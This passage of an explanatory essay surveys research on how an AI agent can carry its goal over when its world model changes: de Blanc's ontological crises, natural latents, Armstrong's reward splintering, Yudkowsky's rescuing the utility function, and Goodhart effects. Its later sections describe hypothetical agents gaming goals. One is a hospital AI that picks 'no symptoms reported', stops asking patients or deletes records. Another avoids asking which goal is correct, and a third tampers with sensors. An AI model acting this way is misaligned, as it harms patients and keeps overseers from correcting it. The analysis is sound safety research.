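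De Blanc describes the round trip as close to an identity, so the agent can nearly recover its original information. This is true of the two ends and roughly true of the old model's inner cells, which return to themselves about 85 per cent of the time, but it is not true of the new model's middle cell. If the agent translates that cell into old terms and back, it is more likely to get the cell to the left (0.360) or the cell to the right (0.355) than the middle cell itself (0.276).

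The match is also looser than it appears from the utilities. When the agent steps right from the second of the five cells, it lands in the middle cell, but the prediction translated from the old model gives that cell a probability of only 0.283 and gives the cell beyond it 0.715. The old corridor is one cell too short, so the simulation has to skip a cell somewhere. With the printed numbers, the whole formula gives a total divergence of about 9.9 bits.

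Ten runs may not have found the best map. Swapping left and right leaves the corridor unchanged but alters the printed maps. For example, the reverse map sends the old second cell to the new left end with probability 0.014, with no counterpart on the right. Either a better map exists, or the mirror image of this one is equally good.

None of this affects the goal, because the right end has its own sensor reading and φ can hardly map it to anything else. If the goal had been to stand in the old second cell, the new second cell would have been worth 1 and the middle cell 0.503. That seems tolerable in a corridor, but averaging can go badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose a map sends a lukewarm bath to "freezing" or "scalding" with probability 1/2 each. The lukewarm bath then gets the average utility of two terrible baths, although most people would prefer it to either. This happens because the method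 treats a new state that lies between two old ones as a gamble on them.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it becomes impractical for large ontologies. The corridor needs two maps of 20 numbers each. A room described by only 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and a map between two models of that size would contain about a trillion numbers. De Blanc also left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and replacement sensors. The temperature agent would need at least a way to handle continuous models, since classical atoms can be anywhere in space.

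### Good predictions do not protect the goal

The sum that the method minimises does not include the utility function. The agent applies that function only after the search has chosen a map, so the search preserves whatever helps one model to predict the other, which may not be what the goal depends on. This limit follows from the formula, although the paper does not discuss it.

Suppose an agent has to return a fish from a tank to a lake. One chute runs from the tank to the lake and another to a furnace, and the agent's only sensor shows whether the tank is full. The model its designers wrote has three states: fish in tank, fish in lake and fish in furnace. The goal assigns 1 to fish in lake and 0 to the other two states. The agent later learns a new model from its sensor data. This model has only two states, tank full and tank empty, because no later reading depends on which chute the fish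 went down.

This example is small enough to solve exactly. The best map sends "tank full" to "fish in tank", and "tank empty" to "fish in lake" or "fish in furnace" with probability 1/2 each. So an empty tank is worth 1/2 whichever chute the agent uses, and the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the lake.

The total divergence is 6 bits for the chutes and about 9.9 for the corridor. The corridor has more states, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but the averages per transition are close, at about 0.6 bits for the chutes and 0.55 for the corridor. The score does not show that one translation has kept the goal and the other has lost it.

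No map could have preserved the goal here, because the new model lacks the distinction the goal depends on. But the agent could have discovered this before acting by translating its old utilities into the new model and back, then comparing the results with the originals. After this round trip, the lake and the furnace are both worth 1/2 instead of 1 and 0. In the corridor, by contrast, the right end is still worth 1 and no other cell is worth more than 0.001. The check requires only the old utility function and the two maps, so it would be easy to add to the method.

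However, it would not catch a translation that reverses the goal. Suppose a coin lies heads up under a cup. The agent can leave the coin alone or turn it over without looking, and its goal is to keep the coin heads up. The new model also has two states for the coin, under unfamiliar names. Turning the coin over exchanges the two states in both models, so the sum is zero whichever new state the method pairs with heads. Both pairings also survive the round trip perfectly. The random starting point therefore decides whether the agent ends up wanting heads or tails. The agent's memory of how the coin was lying could show which pairing is correct, but the formula has no term for the agent's current beliefs.

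Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, usually do include value when they compare states. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) explains one family of these comparisons as a game. A challenger chooses an action in one of two states to expose a difference between them. The opponent answers with the best matching action in the other state. The challenger scores the difference between the two immediate rewards, and play continues from the states that follow. The distance between the original states is the total score the challenger can force. If the designers' model gave a reward for each step the fish spent in the lake, the lake and the furnace would be far apart on this measure, even with identical sensor readings.

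Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extended such distances to states in two different models. They proved that the best results an agent can achieve from the two states differ by no more than the distance between them. They also proved a limit on how much worse than the best policy for the new model a policy learned in the old model can be, when the agent applies it using a map from new states to old, such as φ. One of their tests moved a policy from a simulated wireless network to a realistic one. These results require a reward function for both models. Engineers have both functions when they move a system out of a simulator, but an agent in an ontological crisis lacks one for the new model, and the purpose of the translation is to obtain it.

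### Concepts that a new model has to contain

Two good models of the same reality should agree on many of their predictions, but their hidden states may have little in common, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked which concepts an agent can still be sure of finding in another model.

They work with latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. The bias of a coin is an example, since people see the flips and infer the bias. Take two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

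- **Mediation:** given the value of the variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the variable accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the value of the variable.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Measuring any reasonably large portion of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, the details of one portion tell us almost nothing more about a distant one. Temperature, which de Blanc used to introduce ontological crises, is therefore one of the best candidates for a concept that survives them.

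The central theorem concerns two models that make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. If the old concept is redundant, and the new model's latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, then the old concept is a function of the new variable. The exact case has a short proof. By redundancy, the old concept can be computed from X₁ by a rule f₁ and from X₂ by a rule f₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of the new variable is fixed, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies. The old concept therefore has only one possible value for each value of the new variable.

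This function maps the new model to the old one, which is the direction needed to restate a goal. If the utility function depends only on a redundant concept, any new model that satisfies the theorem's assumptions contains enough information to compute the utility.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved a converse. If the old concept mediates between X₁ and X₂, it must be redundant to guarantee that it will be a function of whatever mediating variable a new model uses. A new model could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, since X₁ has no uncertainty left once it is known. The old concept must then be computable from X₁ alone, and by the same reasoning from X₂ alone. The converse needs the assumption that the old concept mediates. As a commenter on the online version of *Natural Latents* explained, a constant would otherwise count as a perfectly translatable concept, because it is a function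 of anything.

Their numerical example shows how the theorem works when its conditions hold only approximately. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats the process. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. Given the second batch, the uncertainty about the first majority averages 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a single flip of a fair coin. By the theorem, someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, for which either side might come out ahead. A goal stated in terms of majorities would therefore carry over to a model stated in terms of biases, except in those close cases.

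The theorem assumes that the two models make the same predictions, which is a problem for goal translation because the new model usually predicts better. The models need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, so the theorem could still apply to everyday temperatures when the disagreements concern single atoms. However, in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, one of the paper's two authors acknowledged that the theorems do not always hold even approximately when the models agree only roughly. A version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every possible program, avoids this failure, but no real machine can run that method.

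### Extensions in 2026

Redundancy is a demanding condition, so a weaker version of it would cover more concepts. In the weaker version, each part of the world needs to contain all the information about the variable that the other part has, but neither has to determine the variable. Wentworth and Lorell once believed they had proved that whenever a variable nearly meets the weaker conditions, another variable nearly meets the strict ones, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the argument. In August 2026, Lorell published a proof of the claim in *Redux*. He produced it with the help of language models and checked it in the proof language Lean.

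The proof shows that the total error under the strict conditions is at most 1,771 times the total error under the weaker ones. Contributors to the discussion soon reduced this factor to 698 and then to 96, and found that it cannot be less than about 1.948. If a variable's error under the weaker conditions is a thousandth of a bit, the original factor allows a strict error of almost 1.8 bits. That bound is useless for a yes-or-no concept, which never contains more than one bit. With the factor of 96, the strict error is below a tenth of a bit.

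A goal may also depend on many concepts at once, whereas a natural latent puts everything that X₁ and X₂ share into a single variable. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation divides this information among several variables, one for each group of observations that have something in common. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) illustrates the theory with 36 points scattered around four centres, which form two pairs. A good model has a variable for each centre, one for each pair, and one for the shape that all four clusters share. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's results.

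*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes conditions under which the variables of two such models should match one to one. Under looser conditions, each variable in one model depends on a small number of variables in the other. That would still be enough to translate goals, because a utility function can take several inputs. But the worked examples are random walks and sums of dice rolls, and Eisenstat asks for less artificial ones. Nobody has yet used the theory to find "fish" or "warm room" in a learned model.

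### Goals whose concepts fail the conditions

The agent may still be able to translate a concept that is not redundant, because its new model may happen to contain the concept, but this is not guaranteed. The fish's fate is not redundant, because neither the tank sensor nor anything else the agent observes shows which chute the fish took. A commenter on *Natural Latents* thought this difficulty was common, since people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining.

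A concept can also lose its redundancy over time. Before heart surgery, either a stopped heart or a decaying brain was enough to establish death, so the concept was redundant. Once surgery made it possible for one sign to occur without the other, the theorem no longer guaranteed anything about the concept. The guarantee covers only situations where the two models make the same predictions, and an agent that acts on a new goal may well bring about others.

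Designers could make some goals easier to translate by giving the agent more to observe. Suppose they put a fish counter in the lake and a smoke detector above the furnace. Each time the agent empties a tank, either the count goes up or smoke appears. Any model that fully explains these readings must represent where the fish went. If the designers also cared whether the fish felt pain on the way, and pain made no difference to its behaviour, no extra sensor would help translate that goal.

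The theorem also leaves open how the agent should find the function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables. For a redundant concept, though, the proof suggests a procedure. For each state in the new model, the agent predicts what X₁ would look like and applies the old rule f₁ to the prediction. A temperature agent could take a quantum state, predict the readings of a thermometer in one corner of the room, and compute the temperature from those readings as before. It wouldn't have to search through a trillion numbers or match atoms to quantum states.

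The drawback is that the goal again depends on instruments, as it did for the agent that could heat its own thermometer. The agent can get some protection by repeating the calculation with X₂, a second thermometer in the opposite corner. A heater next to only one thermometer would make the two results disagree, and the agent could treat the disagreement as a sign that the old concept of temperature no longer applies. But if there were a heater next to each thermometer, the results would agree even if the rest of the room were cold.

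## What decides between translations that agree on every familiar case?

"Keep the room at 20 degrees" and "keep the thermometer at 20 degrees" agree in almost every situation a designer would think of. They differ when somebody puts a heater next to the thermometer. Mapping new situations to old ones can't settle which rule to follow if the old situations never included such a heater. Stuart Armstrong, the AI safety researcher who introduced the term "model splintering", built a formalism around this problem.

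### Models, refinements and refactorings

In Armstrong's formalism, a model M consists of a set of features F, a set of environments E, and a probability distribution Q. The environments are the combinations of feature values that the model covers, and Q lets us infer some features from others. In a model of an ideal gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, E covers ordinary conditions, and Q encodes the gas law.

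A second model, M* = (F*, E*, Q*), is a refinement of M if it covers all the old environments and does at least as well on them by some chosen standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. M* covers the old environments if a projection q maps a subset of the new ones, E*₀, onto them, so that every old environment has at least one new counterpart. The van der Waals equation, for example, improves on the ideal gas law by adding a feature for the volume that the molecules take up. Here q drops the extra feature, so a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen both project to "a litre of gas".

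A reward function R gives each old environment a number. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the refined model such that

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀.

An old situation therefore keeps its old reward when the agent describes it in new terms. De Blanc also valued new states by mapping them to old ones, but his map covered every new state. Armstrong's projection can leave some new states out, and the equation does not constrain their rewards.

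His main example, borrowed from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a factory with two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, and bleggs are furred blue eggs that glow. The old model has features for colour and texture, and the reward is the number of red objects. The refined model adds shape and glow. In the refined model, the agent could count red objects, smooth objects, cubes or dark objects, because every rube has all four properties and no blegg has any. It could also use any mixture

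α·(red objects) + β·(smooth objects) + γ·(cubes) + δ·(dark objects)

whose weights add up to 1. If there are n rubes, each of the four counts is n, so the total is n as well.

The weights can be negative. One of Armstrong's rules gives one point for a cube, half a point each for smooth and dark, and minus one for red. A rube scores 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1, as it should, so testing the rule on ordinary rubes would never reveal that it penalises red when it should reward it. The mistake stays hidden even if the agent can see only an object's colour, because the agent infers from the red that the object is probably a smooth, dark cube. But a furry, glowing red egg would score −1, and the agent would have a reason to destroy it.

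All these rules agree in a world of ordinary rubes and bleggs. But suppose a world with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs also contains one red, dark cube with fur. That world has one more red object than it has smooth objects.

The same problem has arisen with trained agents. Franklin and colleagues describe CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" both fit every training level. When testers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

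New physics can have this effect too, as in Armstrong's example of total rest mass. In Newtonian mechanics, the mass of a system is the sum of the masses of its parts. In special relativity, a box of gas has slightly more mass than its molecules have separately at rest, because their motion contributes. A reward for "total rest mass" could be based on either the mass of the whole or the sum of the parts' rest masses, and at everyday speeds the difference would be too small to notice.

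### An exception that fits all the data

A more serious defect is that the definition of refactoring allows arbitrary exceptions. Suppose the new object is an ordinary rube. "Count the red objects, except this one" is still a refactoring, because this rube was not in any of the old environments. A similar exception can be made for any new object, and even for the old factory a few seconds later. If splintering meant only that two refactorings disagree, every change in the world would splinter the reward.

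Armstrong compares this rule to "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for a puzzle about induction. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two rules disagree only about emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

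The puzzle is arguably worse for goals than for predictions, though Armstrong does not make this comparison. Someone who expects blue emeralds will discover the mistake when the next green one appears. But an agent that leaves a rube out of its count still predicts everything about that rube correctly, so it cannot discover the mistake by observing the rube.

To fix this, Armstrong admits only "natural" refactorings. A natural refactoring must be close to the old reward in the old environments and have a simple definition in terms of the old reward and the new features. The features must also be simple, since otherwise someone could add one called "red and not that one". A refinement splinters a reward if there is no natural refactoring, or if two natural refactorings differ appreciably. Armstrong concedes that "simple" and "close" are vague, and would prefer to measure degrees of naturalness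 and splintering.

This removes the arbitrary exception, which needs an extra clause, but it does not choose between counting red objects and counting smooth ones, since each rule uses a single feature. When the furred cube appears, the reward splinters, and the agent can at least recognise that its old reward does not settle the case. It might then act cautiously or ask somebody.

Carnap put simplicity last of his four criteria, but here the choice depends mostly on it. Similarity and exactness can't separate the exact refactorings, since each one matches the old reward perfectly in the old situations and gives an exact number in the new ones. Fruitfulness doesn't help either, because the agent has lost the goal it would use to measure it. CoinRun suggests that choosing by simplicity can go badly wrong. "Reach the right-hand end" is probably simpler than the intended goal, "reach the coin",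 since an agent can follow it without knowing what a coin looks like.

Sometimes the correct rule contains an exception that looks contrived. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal imagined that the factory's manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting machine should leave these two alone. If its model has features only for colour, texture, shape and glow, the correct rule must single out two particular objects, which looks as unnatural as excluding one rube for no reason. Adding a feature for being on display makes the correct rule short.

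### In which language is a rule simple?

Goodman saw that preferring shorter definitions does not solve his puzzle. An object is "bleen", the reverse of "grue", if it is blue and someone examines it before the date, or if it is green and nobody does. People who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so green would seem contrived to them.

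Armstrong notes that much depends on how a new feature is defined. A model could record the temperature itself or only its divergence from the standard temperature. Suppose the factory was at standard temperature throughout training. If the model records the divergence, "the number of red objects plus the divergence" is a short rule that fits all the data, because the divergence was always zero. If it records the temperature itself, the rule also has to specify the standard temperature.

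Kolmogorov complexity is the usual attempt at a neutral measure. The complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed reference computer. Switching to another reference computer changes this length by at most a constant that is the same for all objects. The constant hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but reward rules can be very short. A program that leaves out one particular rube among a billion needs about 30 bits to identify it, since 2³⁰ is just over a billion. Two reference computers could easily differ by more than these 30 bits, which would fill less than four characters of ordinary computer text. On a computer with a built-in name for that rube, the exception would add almost nothing to the program's length.

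Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. A search can find a short program, but no general method can prove that no shorter one exists. Under Armstrong's definition, an agent can conclude that its reward has not splintered only if no rival natural refactoring exists, and a search that finds no rival may have missed a simple one.

Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, uses description length to explain how concepts shift, as when astronomers merged the morning star with the evening star, or stopped counting Pluto as a planet. Suppose an agent divides its experience I into two concepts, P₁ and P₂. Hu requires that any one of the three be recoverable from the other two. The measure of a good division is its excess information,

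Δ = K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I),

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. The excess is large if the two concepts duplicate each other or contain material that was not in the experience. When a new piece of experience arrives, the concepts compete for it, and it goes, roughly speaking, to whichever concept allows the shorter description of it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each concept's code gives probability 0.999 to the typical value of each of the four features and 0.001 to the other value. Encoding an atypical feature then takes about 10 bits, and encoding a typical one takes almost none. The furred cube has one feature that is atypical of rubes and three that are atypical of bleggs, so it takes about 10 bits to encode as a rube and 30 as a blegg. Choosing the shorter code classifies it as a rube, and most people would probably agree. But if the factory's customers wanted rubes for their smoothness,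 a furred one is no use to them. The code lengths depend on which features usually occur together, not on why the customers want rubes.

In practice, Hu replaces Kolmogorov complexity with the code lengths of real compressors. For text, a language model can serve as the compressor. It gives each successive word or word fragment a probability p, and the sum of −log₂ p is the text's code length in bits. The model and its prompt format then become part of the reference language. This could help with goal translation, because a model trained on human writing should give "red" a shorter code than "red, except for that one", and its code lengths should match our judgments of simplicity fairly closely. These lengths would be less reliable for a new ontology whose states no human has written about.

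Hu also attaches a "ground" to each concept, such as a few examples, to keep track of which concept is which as their boundaries move. If someone points out a cat in the first frame of a video, a listener using the same procedure can follow it through the rest. Hu proves that small grounds can pick out only divisions with little excess information. Designers might store a few sample rubes alongside the reward, but these would be ordinary rubes, which are all both red and smooth, so they would fit a translation based on either color or texture.

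Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* lists simplicity alongside consistency, respect for the individual, conservatism and analogy with other values as guides that people use when they extend a value to new cases. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of proposals for AI that disturbs the world as little as possible, borrows Armstrong's terms and requires that the chosen refactoring of "low impact" still correlate with what people care about. That is the right requirement, but an agent can't check it without some other source of information about what people care about.

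Honour, another of Armstrong's examples, gives some idea of how much would depend on these other guides. At various times it has covered reputation, chastity, a code of conduct and taking revenge. If Homer had programmed a machine to increase people's honour, its builders would by now have had to decide which of these he valued, and comparing the lengths of the definitions would have been a poor way to decide.

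### Why each translation should start from the original

Refactoring is transitive. If R₂ is a refactoring of R₁, and R₃ is a refactoring of R₂, then R₃ is a refactoring of R₁, because we can apply the projections one after the other. Natural refactoring is not transitive, and Armstrong gives an example that shows why.

In the training factory, every red object is a cube and every cube is red. The agent's first model has only one feature, colour, and the agent's reward is the number of red objects. The agent then moves to a world in which colour and shape vary independently, and it starts to notice shape.

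Suppose the agent moves to the new world before it notices shape. It still sees only colour, so the one natural way to extend the reward is to count red objects there too. When it later notices shape, it keeps counting red objects, so neither step splinters the reward. But if the agent goes directly from the training model to the final one, it finds that "count the cubes" fits the training rewards just as well, and the reward splinters. The agent that moves in two steps commits to colour only because it happened to notice colour first.

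Armstrong therefore wants an AI to start from a model of the original training environment each time it checks for splintering, rather than from its latest translation. This can reveal possibilities that nobody considered during training. In his example, all the rubes in the training factory contained palladium and all the bleggs contained vanadium. If the AI later learns about the metals and finds many rubes with vanadium elsewhere, it can look back and see that the reward might have been for palladium. To do this, it needs a way to find out what the training objects contained.

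Starting from the original would also prevent some of the drift that built up in ancient logic, where each explication was based on the one before. The agent would have to keep its first model and reward, along with a projection that still connects them to its newest model. It should also record later corrections. If an engineer told the agent halfway through that colour was what mattered, it would lose that information by going back to the training data alone.

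The example combines a change in the world with a change in the agent's features. In AXRP's episode *18* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong placed both kinds of change on a single continuum, with new laws of physics at one end. Koen Holtman, who also works on AI safety, preferred to keep them apart. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs, for example, will learn to go by colour and then fail on white cats, although its features and probabilities have not changed. Holtman made the distinction because designers can reduce the risk from a changed world by improving the environment or having the agent detect unfamiliar inputs, and the risk from changed features by limiting how the learning system changes its own model.

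### Keeping the ordinary verdicts

Yudkowsky's *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y takes X's place in the utility function. He models this on the rule that a new scientific theory must still reproduce the old observations. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and scientists then discovered that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky advises valuing the moving particles just as we valued heat before, because heat was made of them, rather than despairing that heat doesn't exist. Anyone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter would still prefer it.

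Yudkowsky distinguishes three agents. One is confused about what to do with its old feelings about warmth, one has erased them, and one has transferred them to moving particles. The last two are both consistent, so the confused agent can't use consistency to choose which of them to become. Yudkowsky appeals instead to the confused person's own intuitions, since few people would want to end up valuing nothing. An AI may have no such intuitions. Armstrong's equation can still rule out valuing nothing, because a reward of zero everywhere is a refactoring only if the old reward was also zero in every old situation.

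The default works well for heat because particle motion accounts for warmth in both ordinary and unusual situations. Yudkowsky admits that other cases are harder. People who valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing might go on valuing both after learning that the two have little in common physically, or they might come to feel differently about one of them. Keeping the ordinary verdicts does not determine how to value a new substance that resembles chilli in some ways and fire in others.

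An AI also has to find the Y in its own model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that programmers might know exactly what a diamond is and still not know how to find diamonds in the agent's model of the world.

Yudkowsky's treatment of mistaken theories comes close to Armstrong's rule about starting from the original. People once thought heat was a fluid called caloric, and someone might have decided that caloric was what made warm things good. After the fluid theory failed, that person could look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky finds it more appealing to go back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and translate that.

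People can do this because they still have the feeling. Yudkowsky suggests it may be lucky that humans can't rewrite their own code, since someone argued out of caring about warmth may still change their mind. An agent whose only instruction was "maximise caloric" would have nothing earlier to go back to, unless its designers had stored the examples or reasons behind that instruction. Yudkowsky leaves open how far back to go. One could keep a person's explicit moral theories wherever they survive translation without much stretching, or discard them all and start again from intuitions.

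### Rewards on symbols that never change

Holtman would rather prevent splintering than resolve it. He proposes that a reward refer only to symbols that every later model must also contain, namely the readings of physical sensors connected to the agent's computer and the commands it can send to actuators such as motors and valves. However much the agent revises its physics, "sensor 3 reads 20" remains meaningful, and the test for its truth stays the same. Holtman regards defining rewards this way as common practice in machine learning.

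This brings back the proxy problem that led de Blanc to reject rewards defined on inputs. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that earns points for newly built cars, which it counts using a sensing system that "might fail or be misled". Franklin and colleagues give the example of an AI that has to minimise atmospheric carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors, which it could do by interfering with the sensors.

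Armstrong's formalism handles this case differently. Suppose the AI's model has one set of features for the objects and another for its detectors' readings. During training the two always match, so "more red objects" and "more red readings" are both natural refactorings of the reward. Once the model includes situations in which they differ, the reward splinters, which warns the agent that it might be about to pursue the readings instead of the objects. Under Holtman's proposal, the reward was about the readings from the start, so it never splinters and the agent gets no warning.

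Actuator commands are a safer basis for some goals, because a faulty sensor can't mislead an agent about a command it knows it sent. A designer could forbid the fish-returning agent from sending the command that opens the furnace chute, and the rule would still apply however the agent's view of what fish, water and fire are made of changed. But if a plumber later swapped the two chutes, the agent could obey the rule and still send every fish into the furnace.

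## What goes wrong if the AI picks the translation that is easiest to satisfy?

Several translations of a goal can fit everything its designers said about it, and an agent can usually satisfy some of them more easily than others. An easy translation can be chosen in three ways. The rule for choosing may favour translations that are easier to satisfy. Even if the rule ignores ease, a wide search may settle on a translation that the similarity measure overrates. Or the agent may influence the rule's inputs, for instance by choosing which new ontology to adopt. This three-way division is an inference from work on agents that learn or change their goals, which rarely deals with changes of ontology.

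### Counting ease in the choice

Here is an invented example. A hospital's AI has the goal "keep patients healthy", and it adopts a new model of the human body that has no state called "healthy". It has two candidate translations:

| Candidate | Similarity to the old goal | How far the agent can attain it |
|---|---|---|
| Organs work as before | 0.95 | 60% |
| No symptoms reported | 0.90 | 99% |

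"No symptoms reported" scores well on similarity because, in the past, patients who reported no symptoms were nearly always healthy. The agent can achieve this goal almost completely by no longer asking patients about their symptoms.

Choosing by similarity alone gives "organs work as before". But a designer might think a similarity gap of 0.05 is too small to matter, and tell the agent to choose the most attainable translation among those with a similarity of at least 0.85. The agent would then choose "no symptoms reported". It would make the same choice if it added the two scores, which total 1.89 for symptoms and 1.55 for organs. In a weighted sum, similarity would need almost eight times the weight of attainability for the agent to choose organs.

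The threshold rule gets worse as the agent thinks of more candidate translations, because the rule gives no credit for similarity above 0.85. "No symptoms on record" might score 0.86 and be fully attainable, since the agent can delete the records.

Using ease only to break ties can still do harm, because exact ties are common. For example, counting red objects and counting smooth ones matched the old factory reward equally well in every old situation. If the agent measures similarity only on old situations, it will choose between the two based entirely on which is easier to satisfy.

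How easy a translation is to satisfy may be some evidence of whether the designers meant it. Designers seldom ask for the impossible, so they probably didn't mean a translation that no agent could satisfy even slightly. By the same reasoning, though, a hospital would hardly buy an AI for a goal that the AI could meet by not asking patients how they feel. And reaching only 60% satisfaction is no reason to reject a translation, because an agent can still prefer 60% to 50%.

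An AI can also favor the easier goal without anyone designing it to. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong 2015) describes an agent that considers it equally likely that its correct goal is to bake cakes or to cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which goal is right. It already knows that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes, bake one, and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided, cause three deaths, and score half of three, or 1.5. So it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause only one death, it would want to ask.

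This agent favors the easier goal without being told to, because it judges each option by how well it would do under the values it would then have. An agent evenly undecided between the two hospital translations would be in the same position. It might average about 0.8 by both treating organs and silencing patients. If somebody told it that only organs mattered, its score would fall to 0.6, so it has a reason to avoid being told.

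### Selecting the measure's errors

Suppose the rule ignores ease and ranks candidates by measured similarity alone. The measured similarity M of a candidate is its true similarity T plus an error E. Let T and E be independent and normally distributed with equal variance, let μ be the average of T, and let E average zero. For a candidate that scores m, the expected true advantage over the average is

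E[T − μ | M = m] = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)) · (m − μ) = (m − μ)/2.

So we should expect half of the candidate's apparent advantage to be error. T − μ and E have the same distribution, so someone who knows only their sum has no reason to attribute more of it to one than to the other.

For example, suppose true similarity averages 0.4, and both it and the error have a standard deviation of 0.08. The best of ten candidates will score about 0.57 on average, with a true similarity of about 0.49. The best of a million will score about 0.95, with a true similarity of about 0.68. The wider search finds a better translation, but it also more than triples the gap between the score and the true similarity, even if the agent has no motive to inflate the score.

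*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this effect regressional Goodhart. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The standard correction is a Bayesian estimate, which pulls noisier scores further towards the average. If all the scores are equally noisy, the correction doesn't change their order.

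If some similarity scores are noisier than others, correcting for the noise can change the order of the candidates. Suppose the average candidate for the hospital's goal has a similarity of 0.5. The state of an organ is hard to compare across the two models, so half of the organ candidate's advantage over that average is error. Symptom reports are easier to compare, so only a fifth of the symptom candidate's advantage is error. The corrected scores are then about 0.73 for organs and 0.82 for symptoms. Choosing symptoms is the right bet if the estimates of noise are right, but the correction favours whatever is easy to measure, which is often also easy for an agent to manipulate.

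Normal errors are also a mild case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same sum of a goal and an independent error under other distributions. In one case, the goal is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution with the same variance, which makes large overestimates more common. As the search becomes more selective, the average true value of the selected candidates rises from 0.5 but levels off at about 0.74. They call this a weak Goodhart effect. The effect is strong if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the top candidates, those with higher scores then tend to have lower true values.

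They suggest that when errors have thick tails, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half the candidates, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The equal variances in the earlier example give a correlation of 0.71, so the limit is 100%, which allows no selection.

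These calculations assume that the error is independent of the true similarity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises Goodhart's law without that assumption, which suits goal translation better because a similarity measure may be most wrong about the worst translations. De Benedetto's limits, for instance, allowed a map that sends every old situation to the same new one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an extreme case of such dependence, in which the error averages zero at every value of the goal but has its thickest tail where the goal's value is lowest. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without bound.

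A measure can work well on every translation a person would propose but fail on ones nobody would think of. *Embedded Agency* calls this extremal Goodhart and warns that the problem may not be visible while the search is weak. Such a failure could lead the AI to an easy translation even if it searches only for similarity. The easiest translation gives every situation the same value, since the AI satisfies it perfectly by doing nothing. If the measure overrates such translations, the search could end there.

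### Steering what the rule has to work with

Even a perfect similarity measure can compare only the candidates it is given. Suppose the hospital's AI has two new models that predict its sensor readings equally well, one with states for organs and the other with states only for what patients report. If the AI adopts the second model, it cannot express "organs work as before", and if it chooses by similarity alone, it will pick "no symptoms reported".

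An agent could arrive at that model for good reasons. *Locating values in the space of possibilities* argues that one could in principle use an agent's values and expectations to decide how to divide the world into states, based on how much it is worth to represent each distinction. A designer with limited computing power might welcome this. But if the agent already favours symptom reports, organs are not worth representing, and the resulting model leaves out the only alternative to those reports. The paper adds that humans do not build their state spaces this way, and would not do best by trying, because several independent sources contribute to them.

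The agent might also choose which purposes count, since the relevant-goals account of fruitfulness gives explicators a good deal of control over that. Perhaps the hospital wanted healthy patients both so that they would live longer and so that they would complain less. An agent that treats fewer complaints as the relevant purpose can defend "no symptoms reported" as the more fruitful translation.

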